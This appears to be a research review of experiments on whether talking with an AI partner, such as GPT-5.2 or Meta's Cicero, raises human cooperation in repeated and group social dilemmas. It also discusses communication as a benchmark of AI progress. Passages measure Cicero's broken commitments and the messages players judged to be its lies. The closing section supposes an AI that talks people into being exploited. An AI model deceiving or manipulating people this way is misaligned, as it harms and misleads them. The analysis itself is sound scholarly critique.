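If a partner agrees to cooperate and then defects, a language model can defect in the next round of a repeated game, so an agreement should be worth more than in a one-shot game. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 234 people who played either with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with each other. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it and in about 85% when they could. That increase is much larger than the one Niszczota and colleagues probably found in one-shot games, but weaknesses in the design make its exact size uncertain. An earlier version of the paper also reached a much less favourable conclusion about the AI.

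### Four treatments

Each participant played seven supergames of the prisoner's dilemma, 30 rounds in all. The payoffs throughout were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and after each round there was an 80% chance that the supergame would continue. Participants who played with the AI knew it was an AI. In each supergame they played with a new copy of the model that had no memory of the earlier ones, just as people in such experiments usually get a new partner. The AI chose its move at the same time as the participant, based on the conversation and the results so far.

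In three treatments, participants played with the AI and could chat with it before every round, only before the first round of each supergame, or not at all. In the fourth, two people played together and could chat before every round. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated.

| Partner and chat | Participants | All rounds | First rounds | Later rounds | Last three supergames |
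|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 54 | 49% | 58% | 46% | 55% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 72 | 84% | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 54 | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| **Person, chat before every round** | 54 | 76% | 83% | 74% | 80% |

These are individual cooperation rates. Anwar and Georgalos report joint cooperation rates separately, and the difference matters most for the human pairs. If each person cooperates in 76% of rounds, both may be cooperating in anywhere from 53% to 76% of rounds, depending on how often their defections coincide.

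A single chat before the first round raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 26 to 45). The effect appeared in the first round. It was smaller in the last three supergames, at 29 points, because people cooperated more with the silent AI as they gained experience.

Chatting before every round added only 0.6 points, compared with 11 points between people in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that cooperation with the AI seldom needed repair in later chats. The AI opened almost every supergame by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first.

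Another possible reason is that participants who could chat before every round exchanged messages with the AI only about half the time (849 of 1,620 rounds), while those with one chance per supergame almost always used it (487 of 504). The length of the chats may also have mattered. Participants had 180 seconds if they could chat only once per supergame and 120 seconds if they could chat before every round, so the single chat gave them more time to settle a plan at the start.

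### Two laboratories

Anwar and Georgalos ran the two treatments in which people chatted with the AI at Lancaster University. They ran the other two, with the silent AI and with human partners, in a different laboratory, so both of their main comparisons are also comparisons between laboratories. If participants in the second laboratory were less cooperative to begin with, the effect of talking to the AI would look too large, and the AI would look too good compared with a human partner.

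A given difference in cooperation between the two laboratories would distort both results by the same amount. The table shows how much of each result would remain if people in the second laboratory cooperated less by a given number of percentage points, whoever their partner was.

| Laboratory difference | Effect of chatting with the AI before every round | Cooperation with the AI, compared with a person |
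|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36 points | 8 points higher |
| **10 points** | 26 points | 2 points lower |
| **20 points** | 16 points | 12 points lower |

The laboratories would have to differ by 36 points to eliminate the communication effect, which seems unlikely. The comparison with human partners is much less robust, since a difference of 8 points would reverse it.

We have some reason to suspect a difference of that size. The human pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment cooperated in 90% of rounds when they could chat before each one, compared with 76% here, even though errors made their game harder. But those pairs came from another group of participants, so their results don't show how the two laboratories used by Anwar and Georgalos compare.

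Even without the laboratory problem, the experiment would not show that people cooperate equally with an AI and a person. Cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI (p = 0.051), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 17 points. In the last three supergames, the difference was 3 points, with an interval from −7 to 13. Anwar and Georgalos say only that they "cannot reject" equality, and they did not set a margin within which they would treat the two as equal.

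### The missing human pairs without talk

Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs who played without talking, so they use Dvorak and Fehrler's data to roughly compare the effect of communication with an AI to its effect between people. A chat before the first round raised cooperation by 35 points with the AI and by 53 points between people.

Talk raised cooperation by more percentage points between people than with the AI, but cooperation between people also started lower, at 26% of rounds without talk compared with 49% with the AI. Talk closed about 71% of the gap to full cooperation between people and 69% of the gap with the AI. It multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 10.5 between people and 5.5 with the AI. There is no good reason to prefer one of these measures, and the games also differed, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

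The missing treatment also weakens Anwar and Georgalos's claim that the machine penalty disappears with communication. To show this, they would first have to find a penalty without communication. Their evidence for one is that participants often defected on a silent AI that had opened by cooperating, but people also defect on cooperative human partners. People cooperated more with the silent AI than Dvorak and Fehrler's participants did with silent people, which is, if anything, the opposite of a penalty, though the errors in the earlier game may explain the difference.

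### A human label on the same silent model

A better test of the penalty without talk keeps the partner's behavior the same and changes only what people believe the partner is. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play three games of 50 rounds each. They told participants that one opponent was a person, one was an AI following rules written by programmers, and one was a language model. GPT-4 Turbo actually chose the opponent's moves in all three games, with instructions to maximize its own score. Participants sat in a glass room facing an experimenter in another, who posed as the human opponent, and nobody was allowed to talk.

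Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with a partner they believed was a person and in 48% with either kind of AI. Both differences were statistically significant (p-values just under 0.03). When participants thought they were playing with a person rather than a language model, they also took about 14% longer to decide and resumed cooperation more readily after a breakdown.

A penalty of about 6 points is close to the 10 points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found with a different algorithm and a much larger sample, and small compared with the 35 points that a chat added in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. In a repeated game, being able to talk to the AI may therefore matter more than knowing it is an AI. But no experiment has varied both in a repeated game with a language model, so we don't know whether talk removes the 6-point penalty or just raises cooperation with any partner.

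Men and women also differed in ways that the overall average doesn't show and that are hard to interpret. The 15 men cooperated most with the supposed person (58%), less with the language model (51%) and least with the rule-based AI (42%). The 15 women cooperated more with the rule-based AI (53%) than with the language model, for which Jiang and colleagues report 42%. That 42% is probably a copying error, because it has the same mean and standard deviation as the men's result with the rule-based AI and doesn't fit the overall average, which implies about 44%. With so few people in each group, the pattern needs to be tested in a larger study.

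### The March version and its human benchmark

The first version of *Playing Against the Machine*, from March 2026, reached a less favourable conclusion. All 126 participants chatted with the AI, either before the first round or before every round. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own, so they compared these participants with 108 people from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment.

Cooperation with the AI started high and hardly changed, while cooperation between people started lower and kept rising. The table shows the March version's averages for the first three and last three supergames.

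| | First three supergames | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 79% | 83% |
| **People, chat before the first round** | 60% | 94% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 83% | 82% |
| **People, chat before every round** | 74% | 99% |

Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but "don't trust it the way they trust other humans". They suggested that people stayed defensive toward the AI, and that designers might have to make it more responsive to emotion to close this gap in trust.

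The October version adds the treatments with a silent AI and with human partners, bringing the total to 234 participants. The results for people who chatted with the AI are the same as before. The new human pairs cooperated in 80% of rounds in the last three supergames, compared with 99% in the earlier human benchmark, so cooperation with the AI no longer looked low.

The new benchmark is fairer in one respect, because the new pairs played without errors, as the participants with the AI did. But errors make cooperation riskier, so they can't explain why the earlier pairs cooperated about 19 points more, when both groups could chat before every round. The difference may be due to the participants or the length of the chat windows. Dvorak and Fehrler gave the earlier pairs only 40 seconds before each round, though it would be odd if less time to talk had made people more cooperative.

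The gap between the two human groups is larger than the 8-point gap between the AI and the new human pairs. Until someone explains why the human groups differ, neither version reliably shows how cooperation with a talking AI compares with cooperation between people.

Anwar and Georgalos also changed another claim from March, that people sent the AI fewer emotional and social messages. They had based it on two language models that sorted messages into five categories. For the October version, they wrote a rule-based program and checked it against their own hand coding. The program found social remarks in 18% to 19% of what participants wrote to the AI, compared with 9% of what they wrote to another person. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that people are colder towards the AI.

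### Working out strategies from choices

Two people can cooperate equally often for different reasons. One may cooperate whatever happens, while the other is ready to defect as soon as the partner does. To tell them apart, Anwar and Georgalos used the strategy frequency estimation method, which economists developed for repeated games. It starts with a list of candidate strategies. Theirs had six:

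- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Grim trigger.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- A strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly.

The method assumes that each participant follows one strategy but sometimes makes a mistake. It then finds the share of participants following each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed choices most likely.

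Suppose a partner defects (D) once, in the second round. The participant defects in the third round and cooperates (C) in all the others.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's choices** | C | D | C | C | C | |
| **Participant's choices** | C | C | D | C | C | |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | C | C | 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C | C | 1 |
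| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D | D | D | 2 |

If people make mistakes 6% of the time, a player using tit-for-tat would make these five choices with probability 0.94⁵, or 73%. The probability is 0.94⁴ × 0.06, or 4.7%, for a player who always cooperates, and 0.94³ × 0.06², or 0.3%, for one using grim trigger. These choices are therefore about 16 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperating.

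But if both players had cooperated in all five rounds, the probability would be 73% for every strategy on the list except always defecting, and the choices would not show what the participant would have done after a defection. Both players cooperated in most rounds of the treatments with chat, so the estimates depend on the few rounds that followed a defection.

Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 56% of participants used grim trigger when they could chat with the AI only before the first round. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy was to always cooperate with the AI, while people paired with other people most often used tit-for-tat (40%). If these estimates are right, people who can keep talking to their partner are less inclined to retaliate against an AI than against a person.

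The estimates are too unstable to be strong evidence for that. In the March version, an estimated 40% of participants who chatted with the AI before every round followed the strategy of always cooperating. When Anwar and Georgalos used only the last three supergames, which lasted ten rounds in total, the estimate fell to 12%. Yet these participants cooperated about as often in the last three supergames as before. Too little data is a more likely explanation for the drop than so many participants changing their strategy without changing how often they cooperated.

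The participants' chats are no better as a check on the strategy estimates. Only 21% of what they wrote before the first round contained any rule for the rest of the supergame. Among the statements specific enough to match a strategy on the list, 25% described grim trigger, far below the estimated 56%. Nobody in the human pairs described tit-for-tat.

### Promises and threats

The AI made promises and threats much more often than people did. Before the first round, it made a promise in 98% of chats and threatened to punish defection in 96%. Participants made promises in 39% of these chats and threats in 11%. About half the time, the AI described tit-for-tat, for example by warning that it would respond to a defection by defecting in the next round.

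Speakers nearly always kept promises to cooperate as long as their partner did. They cooperated in 94% of cases when they could chat only before the first round and in 98% when they could chat before every round. They carried out threats much less consistently. When the partner had defected in the previous round and the speaker's message contained a threat, the speaker defected in only 54 of 108 cases. Some of the other 54 may not be broken threats, because a player can forgive one defection while warning against another.

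Anwar and Georgalos take this as evidence that people feel bound by promises to a machine, as Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland argued for promises between people. But the figures combine statements by the AI and the participants, and the AI made nearly all of them. In the treatment with chat before every round, participants made only about 14 of the 558 threats, so the AI made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases. The result is mainly that GPT-5.2 kept its promises and often gave people a second chance.

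The published figures still allow a rough estimate of how often people cooperated after making a promise. In chats before the first round, participants made about 190 promises of any kind and the AI made about 475. Cooperation followed all but about 32 of them. Even if all 32 were participants' promises, participants cooperated after at least 83% of the promises they made. By contrast, students in Wang and colleagues' one-shot games broke more than half of their agreements with fair agents.

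This does not show that promising made people more cooperative, because participants in this treatment cooperated in 92% of first rounds anyway, and people who intend to cooperate are more likely to promise to do so. In the human pairs, people cooperated 85% of the time after a promise and 78% of the time without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may feel obliged to keep promises they make to an AI, but this evidence doesn't show that they do.

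### Why a dependable AI does well here

Students in the one-shot games often exploited the agents that never broke a promise. GPT-5.2 was also dependable, but people cooperated with it about 85% of the time. The main difference between GPT-5.2 and those agents is that GPT-5.2 could respond to being exploited.

Over five expected rounds, a person playing against tit-for-tat would earn 150 points by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting, the same as against grim trigger. But if the AI always cooperated, a person who always defected would earn 37 points per round, or 185 in total. People could therefore exploit such an AI as easily in a repeated game as in a one-shot game, and for more rounds.

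The AI doesn't have to punish every defection. Suppose it defects in the next round after only half of the person's defections. A person who always defects then earns 37 points in the first round and an average of 27 in each later round, for a total of 145, which is less than the 150 from cooperating. With these payoffs, the AI must punish at least 44% of defections to make cooperating the better choice.

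Earlier language models may have been less forgiving. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, had models play games of fixed length with each other, with simple humanlike strategies and with people. Anwar and Georgalos report that the study found GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection. A partner like that also makes defecting unprofitable, but one impulsive choice by the human can end cooperation for the rest of the supergame. The March version estimates that GPT-5.2 used grim trigger 43% of the time with chat only before the first round, and never with chat before every round. The AI's choices are subject to the same uncertainty as the participants', so this difference may not be real.

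However, incentives alone can't explain the results. Anwar and Georgalos report that the AI played much the same way in every treatment, so cooperating with the silent AI should have paid about as well as cooperating with one that could talk. Yet people cooperated with the silent AI in only 49% of rounds. They may not have known how it would respond, whereas the talking AI told participants its rule in 98% of the chats before the first round. This fits the idea that talk works by helping players coordinate.

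A further treatment could test this explanation directly by giving participants a one-line description of the AI's strategy in the instructions and not letting them chat. If chat helps only through coordination, cooperation should be close to 84%. If cooperation stayed near 49%, something about the conversation itself, such as being able to ask questions or agree to a plan, must have made the difference. As a related step, Anwar and Georgalos propose asking people how they expect an AI to play before they meet it.

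## Groups that mix people and AI agents, and long negotiations

GPT-5.2 could make cooperation worthwhile because each person had only one partner, who could respond if they defected. Many dilemmas, such as a shared fishery, involve more people, and communication seems to help large human groups more than small ones. But there seems to be no published experiment that varies whether people and an AI agent in a group dilemma can talk. The nearest evidence comes from groups that could not communicate, from AI that acts or writes on a person's behalf, and from Diplomacy, a board game in which people negotiated with an AI for hours.

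### One machine among several people

Mutzner and colleagues had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. Nobody could communicate. Each member had 100 tokens per round and saw only the group's total afterwards. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. People contributed 0.4 tokens less when the researchers labelled the bot an AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The whole interval is within the researchers' margin of 5 tokens.

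This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because the bot's strategy made no significant difference either. If people can't tell a member who gives everything from one who gives nothing, they have little reason to care whether that member is a machine. The researchers also didn't preregister the equivalence test, and they treated the 236 participants as independent even though those participants formed only about 80 groups. If contributions within a group had a correlation above about 0.43, correcting for the grouping would extend the interval beyond the equivalence margin.

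Makovi and colleagues did find a machine penalty in groups of four that could not talk. People who believed that all three partners were machines contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round than people who knew their partners were human. In an exploratory comparison, the penalty was absent when people believed that only one or two partners were machines. This fits the idea that a norm of contributing still applies as long as other people benefit.

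The penalty persisted when members could see what each other member had contributed. It disappeared only when they could both reward and punish each other, which cost money and changed the payoffs. It is unknown whether free conversation could also remove the penalty.

A human majority may not always protect cooperation. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which automated co-workers reduced trust and effort in teams, even though the machines outperformed human workers. The experiment used a team production task, where a machine's mistakes or odd timing may be much easier to notice than its share of a common pot.

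### A threat that works in a pair can fail in a group

In the game used by Mutzner and colleagues, each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every member. A member who stops contributing therefore keeps 100 tokens per round and loses the 37.5 they would have returned to that member, a net gain of 62.5. If an AI retaliates by withholding its own 100 tokens from then on, the free-rider loses another 37.5 tokens per round but is still 25 ahead.

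If two of the other three members retaliate, the free-rider loses 75 tokens per round and is 12.5 behind in every round after the first. Over ten rounds, it would end up 50 tokens worse off than if it had contributed. A single AI can't make free-riding unprofitable in this game, however clearly it announces its threat, so it has to persuade at least one other member to retaliate too. Withholding tokens also hurts the members who contributed. Cooperation may therefore be harder to achieve through talk in a group than in a pair, because several members have to agree on a response and understand whom it is meant for.

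In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) found that retaliation by bots did little to sustain cooperation in groups. They arranged 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a person could pay 5 cents per neighbor to give every neighbor 10 cents, or defect by paying nothing. In one condition, every person also had a bot neighbor that played tit-for-tat, but cooperation still declined. The payoffs help explain the decline, since someone with the average 5.4 neighbors saved 27 cents by defecting and lost only 10 cents when the bot retaliated.

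Other bots always cooperated and offered people a chance to change their neighbors. The table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over eight groups in each condition.

| What the bots offered | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| **No bots** | 65% | 36% |
| **To make or break a tie with a random person** | 67% | 68% |
| **To make a tie with a cooperator** | 70% | 32% |
| **To break a tie with a defector** | 60% | 79% |

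The last kind of bot gave people a way to punish defectors without hurting anyone else. All three kinds offered the same number of changes, so the number of offers can't explain the different results. Shirado and Christakis report that bots offering to break ties were also effective when people knew they were dealing with bots.

These bots did not converse, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of talk. It does suggest that a talking AI could be useful in a group by helping cooperators avoid defectors. But pointing out a defector might achieve little if people had no way to leave.

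### What an experiment with talk would need

A person paired with an AI can talk only to the AI, but people in a mixed group can also talk to each other. That could raise cooperation even if the AI never wrote anything, so comparing silent groups with talking groups doesn't show how much of any increase comes from communicating with the AI.

An experiment could avoid this by varying who sends messages. In some groups of four, nobody would send messages, in others everyone except the fourth member would, and in the rest everyone would. The fourth member would be an AI in half the groups and a person in the other half. Researchers could then measure how much more people cooperate when the fourth member also sends messages, and compare that increase between groups with an AI and groups with a person in that role.

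Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Mutzner and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 21 tokens in people's average contributions. If contributions within a group were correlated at 0.3, researchers would need about 72 groups in each of the six conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-token difference between how much an AI's messages and a person's messages raise contributions. That is roughly 1,500 people, fewer than the nearly 2,000 in Makovi and colleagues' experiment.

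The researchers should also show each member's contribution. If players see only the total, an AI can promise 100 tokens and give none without anyone noticing. The messages should probably be public too. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups made up only of language models cooperated 59% of the time without messages, 70% with private messages and 92% with public ones.

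A smaller study could build on the experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues, in which one group member sent the others a single message. An AI could write that message instead, and no one would need to reply.

The nearest existing experiment with mixed groups may be the one in *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026), where people and bots influenced each other through ratings left in a shared digital environment. Even simple bots strongly affected how people behaved. Players can use ratings to share information, but not to make promises or ask what other players intend.

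### AI that plays, advises or edits for a person

An AI can also join a group as someone's representative. Researchers have studied this in the collective-risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to reach a target or all members risk losing what they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which groups of people reached the target mostly when the risk was high, and communication also affected how often they succeeded.

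*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that cooperation and group success increased when participants delegated their actions to an artificial agent. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Delegation may help because people who hand over their decisions can't give in to temptation halfway through. If so, delegation is a commitment that binds people more than a promise would, so the result doesn't show whether talking to the agents would help.

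People may also consult an AI and then decide for themselves. Atella-Suri and Kube had participants play a one-shot public goods game in groups of four, without using AI. Those who knew that nobody else could use it either contributed 9.53 of their 20 tokens on average. Those who knew that other members might be using it contributed 7.39, which is 22% less. (The paper gives the reduction as 29%, apparently because it divides the difference by the smaller number.)

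The same participants then played a weakest-link game, where the group's return depends on the lowest effort any member makes, and each member does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. Average effort was 18% lower when others might be using AI, and participants expected less effort from them. Since nobody gains by making less effort than the rest, a believable message that everyone will try hard might restore much of the lost effort, but Atella-Suri and Kube did not vary communication.

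Advice does not always reduce cooperation. *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 484 participants' choices in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, where one player in some pairs had a chatbot adviser. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, although players without the chatbot saw those who had it as colder and more competitive. Participants could talk to their adviser but not to each other, so this experiment also does not measure the effect of communication between players.

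In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (Dempsey, 2026), players write messages before trust and coordination games, and a language model edits the messages for tone and clarity, summarises them or leaves them unchanged. This kind of design could help test whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others or because they dislike breaking their word. If the model turns "I'll probably share" into a firm promise, the reader expects more, so a writer who knows this should feel guiltier about not sharing. But a writer who only dislikes breaking their word may not feel bound by a promise the model made for them.

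### Playing with people after playing with a bot

A person's experience with a machine can also affect how they later treat other people, which matters in groups that contain both. In Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), 4,171 people in two experiments played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The researchers told some participants that this partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Everyone then played ten rounds with a real person. The experiments did not include messages.

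People who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with their second partner, even though the second was human. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.74 times those of people who thought their first partner was a person. That would lower a 50% chance of cooperating to about 43%.

The effect was larger in the first experiment, with odds of 0.48, but people who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. The researchers changed the pairing in the second experiment, and this difference in suspicion disappeared, so the smaller estimate from that experiment is more reliable.

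The first partner's behavior also mattered. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had played tit-for-tat began the next game with 1.93 times the odds of cooperating, compared with people whose first partner had chosen at random. The effect faded by about the fifth round. A bot that plays tit-for-tat can therefore make people more cooperative with each other for a while, even though labeling it a bot makes them less cooperative.

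Mutzner and colleagues also had people make a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma after their group game, and found no sign that the AI label in the group game affected that choice. But with 236 participants, the margin of error for that comparison is about 13 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a 7-point fall in cooperation.

In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, people reported less empathy for a bot before the game began, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation with people. Conversation might reduce this drop if it makes people feel more empathy for the bot. Harrell and Traeger would have to add a bot that converses to test this.

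### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy gives players far more to talk about than a prisoner's dilemma does. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate freely through cheap talk, then submit moves to try to capture regions called supply centers. Players need allies to get ahead, but each wants to win alone, and alliances help their members largely at the expense of everyone else. The game therefore provides better evidence about promises and persuasion than about how talk affects cooperation that would benefit the whole group.

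Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines a strategic model with a language model. It first plans its moves, and the language model then writes messages that fit them. For example, if Cicero plans to move a fleet to Portugal, it can tell an ally about the move or propose a joint attack that depends on it. S#'s messages also described its current strategy, but Cicero writes in free-form English. Its moves can still contradict what it told another player if it changes its plan after sending a message.

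In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that these results don't show whether Cicero won through conversation or strategy.

Copies of Cicero first played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary English, bare descriptions of moves, or random messages taken from old games. Bare descriptions were the most useful kind, but copies that sent them gained only 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages (95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Cicero's strategy therefore mattered much more than its messages, at least when no people were playing.

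The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew that they would face an AI but not which players it controlled. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Comparing people and Cicero in the same role gives better evidence of its skill. As Austria, for example, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people with 1.0.

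To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. They also used a program to find messages that promised a move the sender then didn't make.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
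| **Person to person** | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| **Person to Cicero** | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| **Cicero to person** | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| **Cicero to Cicero** | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero was about half as successful as people at persuading people. It dates from 2022, so later language models may do better. The figures for broken commitments are less certain, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real.

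If those figures are roughly right, Cicero kept its word more often than people did, yet players marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They may have distrusted it because its messages seemed odd, or because they suspected it was the AI, which they became better at spotting as the game went on. In Wang and colleagues' one-shot games, by contrast, students trusted the cooperative agents more than they trusted people.

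People also admitted to lying more to Cicero than to each other, marking 273 messages to it as lies and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both numbers by all the messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, rather than the six times that the reported percentages suggest. Some of this difference may arise because Cicero was usually the stronger player, not because it was a machine, since people have more reason to deceive a rival who is winning.

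## Communication as a measure of progress in AI

If talking with an AI raised cooperation as much as talking with a person does, that would be useful evidence about the AI. Researchers could then compare AI systems by the size of this effect and see whether newer ones do better. But the obvious version of this measure can rank a worse partner above a better one, and it gives a higher score to an AI that talks people into being exploited. Most existing tests of cooperation in AI also leave out people, communication or both.

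### What the research agenda asks for

The idea that communication can measure progress in AI draws on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in which Allan Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI researchers should work more on cooperation. They list communication among the capabilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding others, making commitments and building institutions. They do not propose communication as a measure of progress, but they come closest when they ask for training environments and tasks in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable".

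Their argument does give a reason to want such a gauge, because an AI system can keep improving at games where one player's gain is the other's loss without getting any better at reaching an agreement. Many of the most famous achievements in AI came in games of this kind, such as chess, go and two-player poker. Using keywords as a rough guide, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning papers concerned games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

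They also describe common ground, the shared background that lets two parties understand each other's messages, as perhaps hardest to establish between humans and machines. They wrote that in 2020, and people can now chat with a language model. But players whose interests conflict still have a reason to mislead each other. A measure based on social dilemmas would test communication between such players.

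### A ratio of two gains

The simplest measure divides the rise in cooperation when people can talk with an AI by the rise when they can talk with another person:

gain ratio = (A_talk − A_silent) / (H_talk − H_silent)

Here A is the percentage of rounds in which people cooperate with the AI, and H is the percentage in which they cooperate with another person. A ratio of 1 means that communication raises cooperation by as many percentage points with the AI as with a person, and a ratio of 0 means that it does not raise cooperation with the AI.

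The table applies the ratio to three invented AI systems.

| Partner | No talk | Talk | Gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 40% | 70% | 30 points | |
| **System X** | 30% | 54% | 24 points | 0.8 |
| **System Y** | 60% | 78% | 18 points | 0.6 |
| **System Z** | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 1.0 |

When people can talk with their partner, they cooperate with System Y more than with any other partner, including another person. Yet Y has the lowest ratio, because people already cooperate with it without talking, so talking increases cooperation less. System Z has a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though people usually defect against it after talking to it.

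This problem is worse because cooperation cannot exceed 100%. If people cooperated with a silent AI in 85% of rounds, communication could add at most 15 percentage points, so the ratio could never exceed 0.5, however well the AI communicated.

One remedy is to measure the increase in cooperation from communication as a share of the largest increase possible. Between people, communication adds 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 50%. The shares are 34% for X, 45% for Y and 33% for Z. Dividing these by 50% gives ratios of 0.69, 0.90 and 0.67, which puts Y first and Z last. The choice of scale matters just as much with real data. The rough comparison between Anwar and Georgalos's experiment and Dvorak and Fehrler's gives a ratio of 0.66 in percentage points and 0.97 as a share of the possible increase. Researchers would therefore have to choose the scale before seeing the results and publish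 all four cooperation rates alongside the ratio.

The ratio can also be unreliable when talk helps human pairs only slightly. If they cooperate in 90% of rounds without talk and 95% with it, the denominator is only 5 percentage points, so each point of sampling error in the AI's gain changes the ratio by 0.2. In some experiments talk does not help people cooperate at all, and the ratio then has no sensible meaning.

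The ratio is imprecise even in a favorable case. With 100 people in each of the four conditions and a standard deviation of 30 points, System X's ratio of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.2. Shrinking the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 participants, so a modest improvement from one model to the next would require a large study to detect.

Researchers also cannot measure the human gain once and reuse it for years. Human pairs who could chat cooperated far more in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment than in Anwar and Georgalos's, and nobody has explained why. Such a difference between groups of people could easily exceed the difference between two AI systems, so each test needs its own human pairs from the same pool of participants.

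### Separating the words from the strategy

If cooperation rises when an AI can talk, its words may not be the cause, because the AI may also play differently, as S# did. Several controls can help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the play.

The first control is a silent agent that plays exactly as the talking one does. This is hard to arrange if a language model makes a fresh choice in each round. For a different purpose, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran them as computer programs. In an experiment with people, such a program could choose the moves in every condition, while a language model wrote messages in only some of them. However, a program with a fixed strategy can't carry out a new plan that the players agree on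 in conversation, so the control may understate what a more flexible AI could achieve.

The next comparison is with a fixed script, such as the single sentence "I'll cooperate as long as you do". If that sentence raises cooperation as much as free conversation does, the AI's ability to converse adds nothing to the result. A program from the 1990s could have sent the same sentence, so the score would be a poor sign of progress in AI.

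The AI could also talk about something unrelated to the game, as people did in the experiments on discussing incomes or farming. This would show whether contact alone makes people more cooperative. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where some participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

Suppose that an experiment with all these controls produced the following rates, with the AI's strategy held fixed:

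| What the AI can send | People cooperate |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 45% |
| **Unrelated chat** | 50% |
| **A fixed script about its strategy** | 65% |
| **Free conversation about the game** | 75% |

Free conversation with the AI raises cooperation by 30 points, but the one-sentence script alone raises it by 20, so only the other 10 points require an AI that can converse. If conversation between people also raises cooperation by 30 points, the gain ratio is 1.0, even though the script alone would produce most of the AI's gain.

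Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest controlling for length and speed too. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In a social dilemma, a chatbot could likewise outdo people by saying more in the time allowed. Limiting its length and speed makes sense for comparing skill with words, but not for learning how people will treat the product a company actually sells.

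### Why skill with words is not cooperativeness

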